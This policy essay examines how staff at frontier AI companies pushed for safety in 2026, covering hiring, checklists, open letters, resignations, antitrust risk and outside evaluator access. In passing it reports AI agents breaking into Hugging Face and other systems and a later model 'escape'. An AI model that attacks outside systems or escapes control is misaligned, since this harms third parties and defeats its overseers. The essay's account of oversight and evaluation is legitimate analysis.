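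Outsiders have also held senior posts during cautious decisions. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, helps run Anthropic Labs, which incubates the company's experimental products. Observer credits Labs with the 2026 decision to withhold Claude Mythos from the public because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. More than 50 organisations got access instead, to strengthen their defences. Krieger later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The Mythos decision shows that a background in consumer apps is compatible with holding back a product, but it can't show what Krieger would have done alone, because he leads Labs with Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder who had worked on alignment, and the most senior managers must have had a say.

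Who holds a few senior jobs at a company can matter more than its employees' average commitment to safety. Ami Vora joined Anthropic in December 2025 after 15 years at Meta, and within months she was chief product officer. Nobody can infer her views on safety from her old employer, but one recruit in a job like hers probably has more influence over a launch than a hundred recruits in finance.

The argument that outside hires can bring in stronger norms supports hiring a modest number of specialists, such as airline safety managers or biosafety officers, and giving them authority. It offers much less reassurance about rapid hiring in general, because most of the 3,500 people OpenAI planned to add in 2026 were not going to be specialists of this kind.

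### Do insiders share blind spots?

Members of a close community may overlook the same problems. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) describe in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions recruit people to AI safety and shape what they study. People who come through the same channels may all worry about a model that deceives its developers and pay less attention to, say, whether hospital staff will trust a model when it is wrong.

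Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009) tested the effect of a newcomer on a group's decision in *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?* Three members of the same fraternity or sorority discussed a murder mystery, and a fourth student joined them after a few minutes. The group named the right suspect 60% of the time when the newcomer came from a different house, compared with 29% when the newcomer came from the same one, although groups with an outsider felt less confident in their answer. The newcomer's presence made the existing members examine their disagreements more carefully, even if the newcomer knew no more than they did.

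The participants solved a twenty-minute puzzle, which is very different from making a launch decision, and none of them could lose a job over the answer. The result is still a good reason to put some outsiders on a safety team. But each group had three insiders and one newcomer. At a company where 60% of the staff arrived within the past year, there may be too few insiders to explain what the tests are for.

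### Can a required procedure replace commitment?

If a company must run a test before every release, an indifferent employee will probably run it because it's her job, and nobody has to risk a career by insisting. A company that expects outside hires to dilute its safety norms could therefore write those norms into its procedures while it still has enough committed staff to do it well. A law such as California's SB 53 goes further, because a company can't drop a legal duty when its workforce changes.

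Surgery offers evidence for and against relying on procedures. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser, Berry and colleagues studied eight hospitals in different countries that introduced a short list of checks, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study compared each hospital with its own past and had no control group, but the improvement was large.

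Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan, Saskin and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be chance, and complications hardly changed.

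Ontario's hospitals were safer to begin with, so they had less room to improve. But they were also complying with an order, whereas the eight hospitals had joined a trial in which local leaders taught their colleagues to use the checklist. A surgical team can tick every box without anyone stopping to check. The same could happen at an AI company whose policy requires a test but doesn't specify how long it should take.

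## Can letters and public resignations move several companies at once?

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Six weeks earlier, more than 1,100 people at rival AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to prepare for a slowdown. Four days before the executives' agreement, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which would have alarmed executives whatever their staff did. Since September the companies have given outside evaluators more access, but they haven't announced a joint slowdown.

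### Why one company's staff can only push so far

Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and each can run a two-week safety test or skip it. The invented numbers below show what one company gains from each choice.

| | Its rival tests | Its rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests | 3 | 0 |
| It skips, and its staff accept this | 4 | 2 |
| It skips, and its staff object or leave | 2.5 | 0.5 |

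If staff at both companies accept a skipped test, each company does better by skipping, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other tests, and 2 instead of 0 if the other skips. Both therefore skip and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had tested.

Now suppose that only the first company's staff object, and that losing some of them would lower its payoff by 1.5. The rival still skips testing. The first company would get 0 for testing alone and 0.5 for skipping, so it skips too. It would test alone only if losing staff lowered its payoff by more than 2.

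If staff at both companies object, each company gets 3 from testing and 2.5 from skipping when its rival tests. Each will now test if it expects the other to, and skip if it doesn't. A letter signed at both companies can change those expectations, because managers at each can see that the other's staff would object too. Economists call this common knowledge, meaning everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it.

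Staff face the same problem among themselves. Suppose 300 researchers would each criticise their employer in public if at least 100 others did, but each knows of only 20 who agree. Nobody speaks, though an organiser who collects names privately and publishes them together can get all 300 to do so.

A letter achieves much less when staff have little power to hurt their employers. Each company then does better by skipping the test, even if everyone knows that everyone is worried, so the companies need an enforceable agreement.

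### Joint letters before July 2026

In March 2023 prominent researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. The letter was widely covered, but no pause followed, as Axios recalled in *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024). Elon Musk, its most famous signatory, incorporated his own AI company the same month. Later that year the Center for AI Safety gathered signatures for its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the danger seriously, and did not ask companies to take any specific action.

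Axios contrasted the pause letter with the letter from OpenAI's staff demanding Sam Altman's return, which got results within days. OpenAI's staff could all leave the company they were addressing, but most signatories of the pause letter had no such leverage over the companies they wanted to stop.

In February 2026 employees of two rival companies tried to combine the two approaches. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for military use, staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they urged their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another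 would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote (quoted in Reece, 2026).

The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google soon after the letter appeared, and Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits. A coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also asked those companies to refuse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). In March, employees of rival companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

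The letter failed. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and reached one with OpenAI that allows autonomous systems to kill, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*. Google signed its own agreement in April. The signatories had shown each other where they stood, but the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier. Few employees seem to have left over the issue. Fortune named one, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that the employees' brief affected the court ruling that Anthropic won in August.

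### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The 28 July statement came out about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together.

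*Pacing the Frontier* asks Washington to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling how fast automated AI development advances. It doesn't list the tools. One might be a way for a company to check that its rivals have slowed a training run.

The letter is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to slow down now. Many readers missed the difference. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold) described the signatories as urging the government to slow AI development so that safety could catch up. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the careful wording let people sign even if they doubted that it was time to slow down or didn't share the most extreme fears. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, signed while saying he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having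 no plan for it would be negligent.

Thezvi strongly supports the statement but would have been more explicit about the danger to human survival. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge, but he also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The statement contained no demands on the signatories' own employers. This made it easier for executives to sign, but it gave staff no promise they could hold the executives to.

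### Who signed it

On the evening of 28 July a reader compared the number of signatories at three companies with their headcounts on LinkedIn, a site where people list their jobs. Thezvi reproduced the results:

| Company | Signatories | LinkedIn headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

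A slightly earlier copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list had 62 signatories from Meta. Almost nobody from xAI, which SpaceX owned by then, seems to have signed.

The shares are rough. LinkedIn's figure for OpenAI is well above the 8,000 staff that the company planned to have by the end of the year. If OpenAI had about 6,000 people in July, nearly 6% of them had signed. September's total of 1,386 signatories is about 5% of the three LinkedIn headcounts combined. Jasmine Wang, a signatory whom OpenAI later dismissed, guessed that signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier companies, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Anthropic has the highest share on any of these estimates.

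Senior people were much more likely to sign than the average employee. Signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind. Their support gave the statement authority, but it also makes the statement weak evidence of staff pressure, because employees who sign alongside their chief executive aren't putting pressure on him.

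Signing openly had become much easier since 2024, when no current OpenAI employee signed the right-to-warn letter by name. Of the 1,134 signatories listed on 28 July, 867 gave their names. The other 267 chose to stay anonymous, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both quickly endorsed the statement.

The two endorsements differed. Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that AI progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment to Gold, and Google didn't immediately reply.

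### Why did people listen to Jacob Coxon?

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had signed the July statement, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training.

He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said that many executives and senior researchers spoke carefully to the press but expressed fear in private. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises an interview he gave to The Wall Street Journal. According to the article, he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere. He no longer thought any company could responsibly build AI beyond human abilities without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

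Coxon, who had worked at two of the competitors, was describing the problem in the table above. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, he argued that warnings like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements among American companies more feasible. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, which he thought might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He accepted that his leaving wouldn't slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

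Colleagues still at the companies then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger gave his own estimate of the danger and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system under control and wasn't clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Marks said he was speaking only for himself. Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who had both signed the July statement, also spoke up that week.

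A New York Times report based on accounts from about a dozen employees, reprinted in the Irish Times, described staff at several companies meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some urged their executives to pause development. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who rarely agree, called for investigations and regulation, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new AI agency. Coxon gave interviews that week, but little is on record about what he has done since.

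Two resignations in February 2026 had drawn much less response. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left on 9 February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay over the company's advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate users. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported both as part of a wave of departures. Neither company seems to have changed course. Fifteen days after Sharma left, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though nothing connects the two events.

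Several differences could explain the contrast. Sharma didn't give a specific reason for leaving, and he went on to write poetry. Hitzig was specific, but about advertising at one company. Coxon accused two companies of the same thing, and people inside both backed him up. He had also helped build the models, so readers couldn't dismiss him as a safety specialist whose job was to look for risks. Most importantly, AI agents had attacked real companies in the meantime. Three resignations are too few to show how much each difference mattered, but Coxon said the hack had raised his concerns, so it contributed to his decision to leave as well as to the attention he received.

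### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The Irish Times reported that its founders want to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin told people considering resignation to also ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

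Each public resignation removes somebody who could have objected next time, and her advice addresses this weakness. In Hirschman's terms, the coalition wants other people's exits to strengthen the voice of those who remain. It also includes people from more than one company, so it could in principle put pressure on several employers at once, which is necessary according to the table.

The coalition may not have much power yet. Nobody has reported how many members it has or any commitment it has enforced. The unions at DeepMind can ask a state committee to order Google to negotiate, but the coalition cannot. American labour law protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it excludes managers and may not cover a campaign about a product's danger to the public. Some employees may also be tired of joining campaigns. Two people told The New York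 Times that colleagues joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed.

### What did the letters and resignations cause?

The order of events in 2026 rules out some explanations:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Staff publish "Pacing the Frontier"; Altman says in a podcast that the pace of AI development may have to slow |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
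| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a model significantly more powerful than Astra |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier"; Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again after another escape |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |

Coxon's resignation can't have caused the August pause, because he resigned after it. OpenAI paused because its agents had attacked another company, and Anthropic also interrupted some training while it investigated break-ins by its own models. Nolan thought growing concern among staff also contributed. This is plausible, since managers would have found it hard to carry on as normal while hundreds of colleagues were publicly worried. But a breach on that scale would probably have forced a pause anyway, and the second pause also followed a breach.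 The first pause didn't slow OpenAI for long, since the company began training its more powerful model ten days after announcing the pause.

The staff more plausibly influenced the executives' statements of 12 September. Altman told an employee meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rivals, just as employees were pressing executives to do so. The title of Amodei's essay echoed the July statement, which had popularised the word "pacing" as an alternative to "pause". But Amodei had signed that statement himself, and Altman had said much the same thing on the day it came out. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei's two main reasons for acting when he did were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown existing safeguards weren't enough.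 At 3,800 words, the essay may also have been in preparation before Coxon resigned. At most, the timing suggests that Coxon affected when the executives spoke and how urgently.

If staff pressure had produced those statements, we might expect executives to be most receptive at the companies where the most employees had signed. The pattern only partly fits. Anthropic had the highest share of signatories, and Amodei went first. But Musk agreed at once, though his company had almost no signatories. Mark Zuckerberg didn't endorse the call, even though Meta's chief scientist and dozens of other employees had signed. An executive risks little by agreeing in public, so the promises that followed are more informative.

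The promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access also has mixed origins. METR had already examined the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Amodei's essay turned this occasional work into a standing commitment, and Altman matched it the same day, perhaps partly because his own staff were watching. In the voluntary White House accord, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The president involved had rejected calls for regulation that month. The accord followed the breach, the essay, the hearings and the publicity, and nothing published shows which of these influenced its drafters.

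In February, staff at several companies were already writing letters and resigning, but without a breach, and their employers conceded almost nothing. This is a rough comparison, but it suggests that the breach was necessary for what happened in the autumn. It is harder to say whether the letters and resignations were also necessary, because there has been no comparable breach when staff kept quiet.

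### Can rivals legally slow down together?

Staff who persuade every company to slow down could create a legal problem for those companies. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to pace AI development could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Another law reduces the legal risk of joint research projects, but it protects such agreements only partially.

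Six days after Amodei's essay, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they cite the July statement, including its reference to competitive pressure not to slow down alone, as evidence that the alleged coordination began months earlier. Staff wrote the statement to create common knowledge, but the plaintiffs are using it to support their claim of a conspiracy.

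The letter looks like weak evidence for the lawsuit. Its signatories addressed the government, and American courts generally don't treat joint petitions to government as antitrust violations. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or to any company deciding on its own to slow down. They object to an agreement between rivals, and public statements of support on the same day aren't necessarily an agreement.

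Antitrust specialists cited in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* disagree about how legally risky a real agreement would be. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies weakened their legal position by talking about slowing down, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks they could have agreed on common safety procedures and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements preventing a catastrophe increase output in the long run, and that the law protects restrictions that are secondary to a legitimate joint purpose.

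A European case shows how an agreement on safety could go wrong. The European Commission fined several carmakers about a billion dollars because, after working together on exhaust-cleaning technology, they agreed not to do better than the law required. An agreement among AI companies to test for two weeks would be useful, but harmful if it also meant that none of them tested for longer.

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration replied that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly looking for a pretext to build a cartel. Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and written that it would help if the government mediated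 or at least enabled such cooperation.

The administration is not alone in distrusting the companies. In *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future accepted that the technology was dangerous but not that the executives warning about it deserved trust. Such critics can point out that a slowdown suits whichever companies are ahead. Staff who want a slowdown therefore need to persuade people who suspect their employers' motives, and they are less likely to succeed if their chief executives have signed the same letter.

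### Have the companies kept their promises?

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among American companies on pace, and then international cooperation. The first is the only step companies can take without an agreement between rivals, and the only one they have visibly acted on.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access. METR will publish its findings. Six METR staff will have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. User data, legal material and model design are off limits. Anthropic can't veto publication but can ask METR to redact information in a few categories defined in advance.

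Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting company, is harder to reconcile with the promise. Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they assess. But Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company while having other significant business with it. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding and access aren't settled.

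OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. Its four agreements restrict whom evaluators can talk to and cover short pilots. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR had proposed a broad survey of how OpenAI's models misbehave, and OpenAI acknowledges that the first phase is narrower. Thezvi points out that none of the agreements includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. A researcher worried about a shortened test would care most about that check.

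OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, and thezvi notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The accord is easier to keep than the pledge, because it requires outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't require that they see what an employee sees. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.
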